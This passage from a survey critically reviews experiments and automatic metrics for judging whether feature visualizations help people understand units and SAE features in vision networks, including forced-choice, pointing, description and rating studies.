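Each of the four kinds of reference helped significantly compared with none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore did not show the claimed advantage of showing causes. Its uncertainties were three to five percentage points, so it could have missed a small advantage, but not one large enough to justify choosing synthetic images over photographs for this purpose.

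Even the benefit over having no references was modest. Two of the researchers who designed the task were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort by the crowdworkers is unlikely to explain this. Simple rules that ignore the references also did fairly well. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hides less of the main object gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the one in which it hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Participants with references were at most about 4 points more accurate than these rules.

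Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. One channel near the end of the network seemed to respond to yellow and black together, and people predicted it well. For most channels, their accuracy was close to chance or a little above, and for one it was clearly below. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the activation.

The sides of the patch were 40% as long as those of the photograph, so it covered 16% of the area. In many photographs, a patch that size would hide an eye together with much of the face around it. Two people who disagreed about whether a unit responds to eyes or to faces would then make the same choice, as in the earlier task. The experiment therefore tests whether synthetic images help people find the important region of a photograph, but it is weaker evidence about whether they help people tell apart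 features within that region. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit its precision.

#### The MACO experiment

Fel and colleagues used a version of the same task in 2023 to test MACO, their method with fixed wave magnitudes. They analysed data from 174 online participants, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw either MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, images made with Olah and colleagues' method, or no visualizations. All participants made predictions about 19 output classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

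The placement of a patch can matter a lot. In their pilot study, the researchers followed the 2021 design and put the second patch wherever it left the activation highest. This was often on the background, and participants who saw no visualizations were right in 83% of trials, presumably by choosing the copy with the object in view. For the main experiment, the researchers put the second patch on a different object or on another part of the same one.

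They report the results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. MACO raised the log-odds by 0.92 without the mask and 0.69 with it, compared with no visualizations. If people would otherwise be right half the time, an increase of 0.92 raises the odds from 1 to about 2.5, which is an accuracy of 72%. The images made with Olah and colleagues' method did not help significantly, and both versions of MACO did better than them.

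MACO therefore helped people predict what the networks would do, which its recognizable images and automatic scores had not established. But the experiment did not compare MACO with photographs, so it does not show whether MACO helps people as much as photographs would.

The choice of output classes also makes the result hard to extend to hidden units. Output classes have names, and the ones here included broccoli, hot dogs and peacocks. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, and the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. In such cases, the prediction task is again close to a recognition task. Participants need more than recognition when both patches cover parts of the same object, because they then have to know which part has more effect on the network's output.

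### Objections to the comparison with photographs

Defenders of feature visualization can reply to these results by questioning the method that produced the images, the units the researchers tested, or the task.

The reply about method has some merit. The experiments that compared synthetic images with photographs all used Olah and colleagues' method, which researchers had tuned mainly on GoogLeNet. For their nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues had to devise a way to set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. They rejected an existing procedure for vision transformers because one of its steps seemed hard to justify. They concede that a better explanation method might make the same networks look more interpretable. The MACO experiment supports this because it found a real difference between two methods on the same networks. Fel and colleagues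 suggest that photographs won the earlier comparisons because synthetic images looked unrealistic and because researchers tested them in isolation.

There is some evidence against the second part of that suggestion. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, participants in the mixed condition saw five photographs and four synthetic images for the same channel, and researchers often study a unit with both kinds of image. These participants were no more accurate than those who saw only one kind. However, the synthetic images were Olah and colleagues', and combining photographs with MACO images might work better.

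#### Neurons and directions

One objection is that a single neuron or channel may be the wrong thing to explain. Superposition can make a neuron respond to a mixture of concepts, and no image will make that mixture easy to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a match between features and individual units, but they take their participants' above-chance accuracy as a sign that the assumption is not entirely wrong.

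Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested the alternative with 481 participants, who gave 16,835 responses in three experiments. Two experiments used ResNet50 and one used VGG16, with 80 neurons from each network, and for each neuron the researchers chose a direction to compare it with. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorization:

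$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \geq 0, \quad D \geq 0.$$

Each row of $A$ holds the layer's activations for one input, $D$ holds the directions, and $Z$ holds their amounts, as in a sparse autoencoder. These layers never output negative values, so the method also requires $Z$ and $D$ to be nonnegative.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated either a neuron or a direction, and nine contrasting photographs, then chose between two queries. They were consistently more accurate with directions than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

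The choice also changed which network came out ahead. Colin and colleagues measured how widely each direction $d$ spreads over the $p$ neurons in its layer:

$$h(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}.$$

Here $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the direction's entries and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is its length. In a layer of four neurons, a direction that involves only one neuron scores 1, an equal mixture of two scores about 0.59, and an equal mixture of all four scores 0. By this measure, concepts overlapped more on individual neurons in ResNet50 than in VGG16. This made ResNet50 harder for people who saw neurons, and its advantage over VGG16 appeared only when the researchers compared directions.

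These results support the objection that tests on neurons underestimate how understandable a network is. Every participant in this study saw photographs, so the results do not show whether synthetic images would become as helpful as photographs if researchers tested both on directions. A direction that stands for one thing should be easier to show in a single synthetic image, but the photographs that activate it most should also have more in common, so both kinds of explanation may improve.

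#### Photographs as references for photographs

A common complaint about the task is that photographs had an unfair advantage. The queries and the photographic references came from the same collection, and both were chosen because they activated the unit strongly. A participant could therefore match them on lighting, setting or kind of object without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues anticipate this complaint and reply that natural images are the right test because people want explanations of how networks treat natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images had argued that these images can show more precisely what a unit responds to because they are not limited to the natural image distribution. If so, the added precision should have helped with natural queries too.

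Their reply justifies testing on photographs but does not rule out matching on irrelevant content. If a channel responds to fences and its top photographs all show sheep behind fences, a participant who thinks it responds to sheep will usually still choose the right query, which would inflate the score for photographs. The occlusion task reduces this problem because both queries are copies of one photograph and so share the same setting. In that task, the two kinds of reference worked equally well. On this evidence, photographs are better for predicting which pictures activate a unit, and about as good for finding the part of a picture that activates it.

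Participants in all of these tasks also predict strong activation. Borowski and colleagues caution that their 82% is close to an upper limit, since their queries came from opposite extremes of activation. The near-chance results with less extreme queries in 2023 justified this caution.

### Correct answers from uninformative references

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin and colleagues use a control experiment to raise a different problem with the older task. A participant can sometimes find the right answer by working out what the unit does not respond to. In one example trial, corn appears in both the weakly activating references and one of the queries. The participant can reject that query and answer correctly, even if the strongly activating references make no sense to them.

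To measure how much this helps, they repeated trials from the 2023 study of nine networks. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants who relied on them should have been right half the time.

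Participants did significantly better than chance for both networks. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Ruling out the wrong answer was apparently easier for ResNet-50 than for the transformer.

In the 2023 study, people had been right in 83% of trials for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines:

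$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0, \qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4.$$

The transformer is now ahead by 3.4 points. (The paper gives its gain as 27, although the subtraction yields 26.4.)

The reversal is less secure than it looks. Sampling error in the two baselines alone makes the 3.4-point lead uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, and the original 83% and 80% have errors of their own. Subtraction is also only one way to correct for a baseline. Participants who start at 60% can improve by at most 40 points, while those who start at 53.6% can improve by 46.4. We can instead ask what share of the possible improvement the informative references achieved:

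$$\frac{83 - 60.0}{100 - 60.0} = 57.5\%, \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} = 56.9\%.$$

By this calculation, the two networks are practically tied. Both corrections also assume that people rule out answers just as often with good references as with useless ones, which may not be true. Colin and colleagues' paper was still under review in 2026. Still, their data show that the original 3-point lead is not evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

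#### Consequences for the older results

The missing baselines matter most for comparisons between networks. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two of the nine networks, and the other seven could fall within the same range or outside it. The 2023 scores for photographs were so close that differences of a few points between baselines could change the whole ranking. This weakens the evidence that scale brings no gain, without providing evidence that it does. The same paper's pointing and description tasks are a better way to compare networks because they offer no wrong option to rule out.

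The baselines also suggest that part of a score of 80% may come from ruling out wrong answers. This may account for 10 of the 33 points by which ResNet-50's score exceeded chance, and 3.6 of the transformer's 30. Most of people's gain over chance with photographs still seems to come from the strongly activating references.

The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is safer in one respect, because it involves the same units in the same network, so any baseline shared by both kinds of reference cancels out. But the baselines may differ, because in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, and again in 2023, participants in the synthetic condition saw synthetic images on the weakly activating side too. A photograph of corn is easy to reject after seeing other photographs of corn as weakly activating references, and probably harder to reject after seeing a synthetic image that only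 suggests corn. Some of the advantage of photographs could therefore come from the weakly activating references. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants stressed that these references were important to their decisions. The condition with no references, in which people were close to chance, could not have revealed the problem, because it also left out the weakly activating images.

Borowski and colleagues also tested people without any weakly activating references. With one strongly activating image, participants could not learn from the references what the unit ignores, and photographs still led by 73% to 64%. Photographs also led when participants saw nine strongly activating images and no weak ones. This shortcut therefore does not fully explain the advantage of photographs, though it may have enlarged it. The lead was 9 points with one strong reference and 19 points with nine strong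 and nine weak ones, but some of that increase must come from the larger number of examples.

The finding that synthetic images help at all still holds for the same reason. People who saw a single synthetic image, without a weakly activating reference, were 64% accurate, which is above chance. The occlusion experiments did not use weakly activating references either, and they measured how well people do with no references, so the 2026 control does not affect their conclusions.

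## Experiments in which people name, rate or locate what they see

Forced-choice scores combine perceptibility with accuracy. Other experiments ask people directly how clear an image is, what it shows, or where in a new photograph they expect to find the same thing. These experiments measure perceptibility better. Whether the answers are also evidence of faithfulness depends on what researchers compare them with, which may be a class label, a set of photographs, other people's answers or the network's activations.

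### Ratings and descriptions of VITAL images

The simplest approach is to ask for an opinion. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no special knowledge of the field looked at displays of features and rated whether each feature was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers had rated features themselves and recruited the students to reduce their own bias. A "yes" means only that a student saw some pattern, so two students who answered "yes" may have seen different patterns.

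In their first study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to rate images made by different methods. In one task, the volunteers read the name of an ImageNet class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected it. In another, they rated how well an image of a hidden unit matched patches of photographs that strongly activate that unit. Görgün and colleagues report about ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) for VITAL as for competing methods in both tasks.

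They acknowledge that the class name reveals the answer. Someone who has just read "candle" will look for a candle, so the rating measures how well the image matches that expectation, as it did when people judged heatmaps of generated faces. The task with patches has a different problem. VITAL imitates the patches that activate a unit most, and participants judged its image by how closely it resembled patches of the same kind. MACO, the only competitor in this task, does not use such patches. A high rating for VITAL therefore shows mainly that it imitated the patches successfully.

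In the last task, volunteers described a class image in a word or short phrase, without any hints. A program then scored how similar each description was to the hidden class name, using a text encoder, which turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For "espresso", one group saw VITAL's image, another saw MACO's, and a third saw one from DeepInversion, an earlier method that makes images only for output classes. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's similarity was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

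This is good evidence that people can recognize VITAL's class images, but we learn little about the network from it. The class name describes what the designers wanted the unit to detect. If the unit had learned to recognize espresso by the saucer, a picture of a full cup would still get a high score. VITAL would also tend to produce the full cup, because it builds its class images from photographs of the class.

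In their second study, Görgün and colleagues compared 42 participants' answers with the network's activations. They used the occlusion task from 2021, in which people predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates a unit more. Participants answered questions about four output classes and nine hidden units of ResNet50, and rated their confidence on a scale with a maximum of 3.

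| Method | Classes: correct | Classes: confidence | Hidden units: correct | Hidden units: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |

These differences amount to a few answers. The percentages for classes are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean three wrong answers with MACO and none with VITAL. The percentages for hidden units are consistent with 126 answers per method, and in that case VITAL leads MACO by 6.3 points, with a sampling error of about 6.6 points in either direction.

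The scores are also suspiciously high. Crowdworkers in the 2021 experiment were 67% accurate with Olah and colleagues' images of hidden units, compared with 87% here, so these trials were probably much easier. Without a group that saw no visualizations, it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the photographs alone. In Fel and colleagues' pilot, much of it did.

### Blinded ratings by four people and two AI models

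Zhou and colleagues ran a blinded pilot study to test EnergyDPS, their method of steering a diffusion model by a unit's activation. They picked 100 random SAE features from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels. For each feature they made four images with EnergyDPS, four with MACO and four with DiffExplainer, which steers a generator through words. The raters were four people and two AI models that can process images, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. They saw each set of four images as a grid, without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (they could not really see a shared concept) to 4 (it was very clear).

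| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average. Zhou and colleagues report human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, but these figures match the average ratings from only the first three people. With all four people included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

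The raters used the scale so differently that one person's scores can change the order. Person 3 gave nearly every MACO grid the lowest possible score, while person 1 gave the same grids an average of 2.77. The study therefore covers a reasonable number of features but has far too few raters to estimate how clear a typical viewer would find the images.

Raters could probably tell the methods apart even with the names left out, because a diffusion model's images look like photographs and MACO's do not. The instructions reserved the top score for concepts supported by "visually informative images", which may have encouraged raters to reward realism.

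Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the raters' descriptions agreed. A text encoder turned each description into a list of numbers $t_i$, and they calculated the variance of these lists, using each rater's clarity score $w_i$ as a weight. The standard weighted variance is

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i \lVert t_i - \bar t\, \rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \bar t = \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

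The measure $V$ is zero if all descriptions are identical. If two raters give descriptions a distance $d$ apart and choose the same clarity score, $V$ is $0.25\,d^2$. If one chooses 4 and the other chooses 1, $V$ falls to $0.16\,d^2$, although the descriptions are just as different. $V$ therefore mixes agreement about the concept with disagreement about how clear it is.

The variance was 0.2917 for MACO, 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2505 for EnergyDPS. DiffExplainer's variance was closer to EnergyDPS's than to MACO's, but Zhou and colleagues say its images often show something different from the feature's top photographs and the other methods' images. If they are right, raters agreed fairly well about images that often misrepresented the features.

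This study did not compare any description with the feature itself. The three methods reached similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5, but strong activation alone does not make an image accurate.

In a separate test, GPT-5.4 alone rated EnergyDPS images of 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE features. The average score was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for SAE features, and 28% of neurons and 74% of SAE features scored above 2.5. This fits the earlier finding that people predict directions better than they predict neurons, although ratings from a single AI add little support.

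### Clicking where a feature should be active

In one of the tasks Colin and colleagues used, participants saw an explanation of an SAE feature and then a new photograph, and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. None of the tasks included a wrong option that participants could rule out.

The researchers compared six vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were supervised models, which learn from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text. All four were about the same size as ViT-B. The researchers recruited about 440 people online and kept the 377 who passed practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time. They gave about 13,400 responses.

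To choose comparable features, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and found the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model. These covered between 545 and 1,305 different features, depending on the model, because one feature can be important for several photographs.

They scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. The heatmap came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let $p$ be the fraction of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the one at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same fraction for the heatmap's average value. The score is

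$$L = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the average value is at $p_\mu = 0.6$ and someone clicks at $p = 0.9$. The score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.875$. A click at $p = 0.3$ would score 0.25, and a click on a spot with the average value would score 0.5.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would usually average less. Every value of $p$ is equally likely for a random click, so the expected score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.45 in this example. When a feature is active in one small spot, the few very high values pull up the average, so $p_\mu$ might be 0.8 and random clicks would average 0.35. The scale therefore slightly penalizes features with concentrated activation. This penalty cannot explain the main result, because the models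 with more concentrated features scored higher.

A more serious concern is that people don't click at random. Each feature was important for classifying the photograph that participants clicked on, so it was probably active on the main object in many trials. Participants might therefore do well by ignoring the explanation and clicking on the most conspicuous object. This strategy could also work better for supervised models, if their features are more concentrated on the labelled object. A group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how much this strategy contributes to the scores.

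Even so, this task gives better evidence of faithfulness than a rating, because a click is a prediction about the network's response to a new image. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because clicks are scored against a heatmap, which is itself an explanation and may be wrong. Colin and colleagues checked this by rescoring the clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S, which had been slightly ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP, fell about 3 points behind them.

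### Describing features in free text

In the other task, participants saw the same kind of explanation, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for "fit" and "agreement". To measure fit, they used a version of CLIP to score how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs that activate the feature most. The crops were taken around the point of highest activation. Descriptions of unrelated features had an average fit of 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, calculated with a text encoder.

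The table gives each model's scores, with the pointing score out of 100.

| Model | Pointing | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

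All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B in pointing, fit and agreement. The scale for fit is narrow, so the differences look tiny. ViT-B scored 0.083 above the average for unrelated descriptions and SigLIP 0.063, about a quarter less. Because CLIP was both a scorer and a model under study, Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other encoders. ViT-B still came first and SigLIP last among the models of that size.

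The result also does not seem to depend on one particular set of SAE features. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and looked for features that appeared in both. About half of CLIP's and DINOv3's features appeared in both, compared with 84% of DINOv2's. Counting only these stable features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all the foundation models.

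*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same gap with a similar pointing task. The paper comes from the same research group, so it is not independent confirmation.

The strongest predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features' activation was. Across the six models, the rank correlation between concentration and score was 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for fit and 0.82 for agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that a feature active in a small area gives people something definite to look at, while one spread over the image leaves them guessing what the active areas share. With only six models, the effect of concentration is hard to separate from that of other properties that vary with it. The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models, because classifying ImageNet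 photographs is closer to what those models learned to do.

For feature visualization, the main limitation is that every explanation combined a MACO image with photographs and heatmaps. Participants could have ignored the MACO image, which the instructions warned could look "a little bizarre or unnatural", and relied on the photographs. In most forced-choice experiments, photographs had been more useful than Olah and colleagues' synthetic images. The study therefore measures how well people understand features with the combined explanation, and its results cannot show whether the MACO image contributed. Testing each part separately would show whether the MACO image helped, made no difference or misled people.

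Fit is also only a partial check on accuracy. A description gets a high score if it matches the photographs the participant has just seen, even if it names something that only appears alongside what activates the unit. The crops reduce this problem by leaving out most of the background. But if a unit responds to fur texture, a crop may still show a dog's ear, and "dog's ear" will fit it well. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that fit is an approximation and that they had no direct way to check a description against the feature.

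### Confidence and accuracy

DINOv2 is the clearest case of confidence without understanding. It ranked first in confidence but last in pointing and agreement, and second to last in fit. Researchers have treated it as a reference for interpretable representations, and Colin and colleagues warn that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. DINOv2's features might give this impression if their top photographs all contain one obvious object but the activation covers both the object and its surroundings. People would then name the object confidently without knowing where the feature is active.

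Colin and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.34 between confidence and fit and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. They do not say whether they calculated these across models or features, but the correlations across the six models in the table are 0.26 and −0.20, so the published figures were probably calculated across features. A confident description is then somewhat more likely to be a good one, but average confidence is a poor guide to which model people understand better.

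Confidence followed accuracy more closely in Görgün and colleagues' occlusion study, where participants were more confident with the methods that led to more correct answers. But nearly all the answers were correct, so participants had few chances to be confidently wrong. The task was too easy to test the situation in which confidence is most likely to mislead, when the picture is clear but the question is hard.

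### When people agree on a wrong reading

Ten people who see the image for the invented snow unit may all confidently write "husky", and they would all be wrong. Their agreement shows that the image conveys the same thing to different people. It is evidence about the unit only if the image accurately shows what the unit responds to, and showing it to more people cannot establish that.

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined which sentences most strongly activated directions in the language model BERT. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top sentence sets for individual coordinates (neurons), 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Finding a pattern therefore did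 not help distinguish a neuron from an arbitrary direction.

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. BERT represents similar sentences by similar activations, so the sentences at the extreme of almost any direction have something in common. But what they have in common depends on the collection they come from. One coordinate received three confident, incompatible descriptions for three different collections. Imagination also contributed, since one annotator found 40 patterns in 25 directions and another found 30 in 52.

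A similar control would be useful for feature visualization, because Olah and colleagues judged random directions only by eye. If raters scored visualizations of random directions as highly as visualizations of SAE features, high scores would be weak evidence that a method had found meaningful features.

Experts may need to reread the original examples to tell whether a description that several automatic explainers agree on is correct. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed descriptions of features that respond to text, including some with such a consensus. One expert adopted the consensus description "careful examination of records", then reread the examples, found several mismatches and marked the feature for revision. Another rejected the consensus description "missing" because few examples seemed to match, but accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

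People who agree on a name may also understand it differently. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two SAE features and then predict how active each would be in different parts of new images. Most people named the features correctly as "branches" and "water". But the correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and for water it varied greatly between people (standard deviation 0.31). The feature was inactive in six of the 20 test images. The seven participants who recognized all or nearly all of these cases had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A word like "water" leaves open whether the feature responds to wet sand, a glass of water or a distant lake, and people need to know this to make good predictions.

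Disagreement can be misleading too. If one person calls the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and car bodies "cat" and another calls it "car", their agreement is low, but each has correctly named part of what activates it. An agreement score would rank this unit below the snow unit, which everyone mislabels "husky".

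## Automatic scores for recognizability and faithfulness

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. According to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, the 2023 forced-choice study of nine networks cost $12,000. Researchers proposing a new visualization method usually want to compare hundreds or thousands of images, so they use scores that a program can calculate. A score calculated from the image alone cannot measure whether the image faithfully represents a unit, because the score would be the same for any unit.

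### Activation reached

The simplest score is the activation itself, $s(x)$, which the program computes by feeding the image to the network. It is good for detecting failed searches. When Zhou and colleagues applied DEXTER, which steers a generator through words, to one SAE feature, their best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

A high activation is less informative. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered their generator toward an SAE feature and a written description of a great white shark at the same time. Across four of the resulting images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while a score for how well the image matched the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8. The images' content changed greatly, but their activations were too similar to show which one represented the feature best.

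An activation of 15 also means little until we know what photographs achieve. Görgün and colleagues made this comparison for 90 hidden units of ResNet50. For each unit, they made three images with each method and collected the 50 photographs that activated the unit most. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen visualization $v$ activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph $c$ from this set:

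$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(v) > s(c)\big).$$

The average was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Olah and colleagues' method and 0.26 for MACO. The methods ranked in the same order on a second score, the difference in mean activation (0.16, −0.81 and −0.97).

Surprisingly, the two methods designed to maximize activation did worse than VITAL, which imitates photographs. One possible reason is that Görgün and colleagues ran both with MACO's noise and random crops, so the search maximized the average activation over altered copies instead of the activation of the finished image. When Fel and colleagues removed the noise and crops from MACO, the class score more than doubled. An image may therefore have a low AUC because of the search settings, even if it shows the right thing.

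### Recognition by the explained network

When a visualization is meant to show an output class, a program can check whether the network assigns the image to that class. Görgün and colleagues did this with three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and also used CLIP to classify the same images. The first number in each cell is the percentage that the explained network classified correctly, and the second is the percentage for CLIP. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the explained network had classified correctly.

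| Network | Olah and colleagues' method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 12.9 | 100 / 29.9 | 99.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 7.2 | – | 99.97 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 100 / 10.0 | 99.9 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 3.9 | – | 99.8 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 17.5 | – | 89.6 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

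Olah and colleagues' method and MACO both maximize the raw score of a class. This can raise the scores of other classes even more, and the network often assigned the resulting images to another class. For example, ResNet50 gave MACO's image for "Maltese dog" a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef. A low percentage is therefore a useful warning that an image contains something other than its target.

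A high percentage shows only that the network assigns the image to the intended class. The unrecognizable images of 2014 reached 99.99% confidence. Plug-In Inversion, another method in the VITAL comparison, produced images of ConvNeXt's classes that the network always classified correctly, but CLIP recognized only 2% of them. Görgün and colleagues also point out that DeepInversion directly optimizes the class score, so its perfect accuracy is expected.

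### Recognition by a second network

An image that exploits a peculiarity of one network is less likely to work on another. Fel and colleagues therefore tested their visualizations on six other classifiers and recorded how many each one classified correctly. They used 500 images per method for each of the three networks they were explaining.

MACO did better than Olah and colleagues' method in all 18 comparisons. On average, the six classifiers correctly classified 81% of MACO's images for FlexiViT, 64% for ViT and 91% for ResNetV2. The older method averaged between 38% and 40%. MACO's lead ranged from 11 points, for MobileNet and Xception on the ViT images, to 70 points, for VGG16 on the ResNetV2 images.

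These percentages are hard to reconcile with the VITAL comparison, in which ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the images MACO made for it. ResNetV2 is a different version of the network, and the two groups used different software, image sizes and numbers of steps. Each score applies to one implementation of a method, so comparing scores across papers can be misleading.

#### Shared blind spots

A second network can make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both learned from the same photographs. If several networks have learned to identify cows by grass, a picture of grass will transfer well between them although it shows no cow. In 2014, AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet on a fifth of the unrecognizable images, so a label can transfer even when people recognize nothing in the image.

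A faithful image can also transfer badly. For example, an accurate visualization of the copy of CaffeNet trained on photographs with swapped colours has the swapped colours too, so a network trained on ordinary photographs may be less able to recognize it. Images transfer better when they show features that networks share, but a researcher may be looking for the features that make one network unusual.

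#### CLIP as a judge

CLIP learned from images and captions, so it is somewhat more independent of an ImageNet classifier. Görgün and colleagues inserted each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a" and averaged CLIP's representations of the phrases. They counted an image as recognized if CLIP's representation of it was closer to the average for the right class than to the averages for the other 999.

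CLIP recognized more of VITAL's images than of the other methods' images for all five networks. For ViT-L-16, it recognized 68.2% of VITAL's images, compared with 64.8% of the real photographs. This is plausible because a visualization can be a clearer example of a class than most photographs, but it also shows that recognition by CLIP does not measure faithfulness. For example, the whole mushroom in VITAL's "agaric" image helps people recognize the class, even though the network seems to rely mainly on the cap.

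CLIP's scores also differed from the researchers' own impressions in one case. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 pixels across than at 224. For ResNet50, however, CLIP recognized 12.9% of the smaller images and only 1.6% of the larger ones, and ResNet50's own accuracy fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. The researchers describe their impression as subjective, and it may be wrong, but the larger size may also make the images easier for people to read and harder for the networks to recognize.

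#### Recognition by AI models and by people

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of this difference in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They tested whether Gemma 3 4B, which processes both text and images, represents a word and a picture of the same thing similarly. They took the model's representation of a word such as "Jupiter" in one layer and searched for an image with a similar representation there. GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, then made ten one-word guesses about what each image showed, and a smaller model judged whether each guess matched the concept.

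The researchers tested more than 100 concepts in seven layers. When they told GPT-5 the category, it recognized about half of the animal and activity images made from the first layer, and about 70% of the season images from that layer. Without this hint, it reliably recognized only animals. The hint matters most when a category is small, since someone who knows that an image shows a season has a one in four chance of guessing which one.

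Wybitul and colleagues report that many of the images GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for people to recognize. This is a minor problem for their own question, because if an independent model can identify Jupiter in an image made from a word's representation, the representation must have contained some visual information about Jupiter. But they say that an explanation for people must be recognizable to people, which is a stronger requirement.

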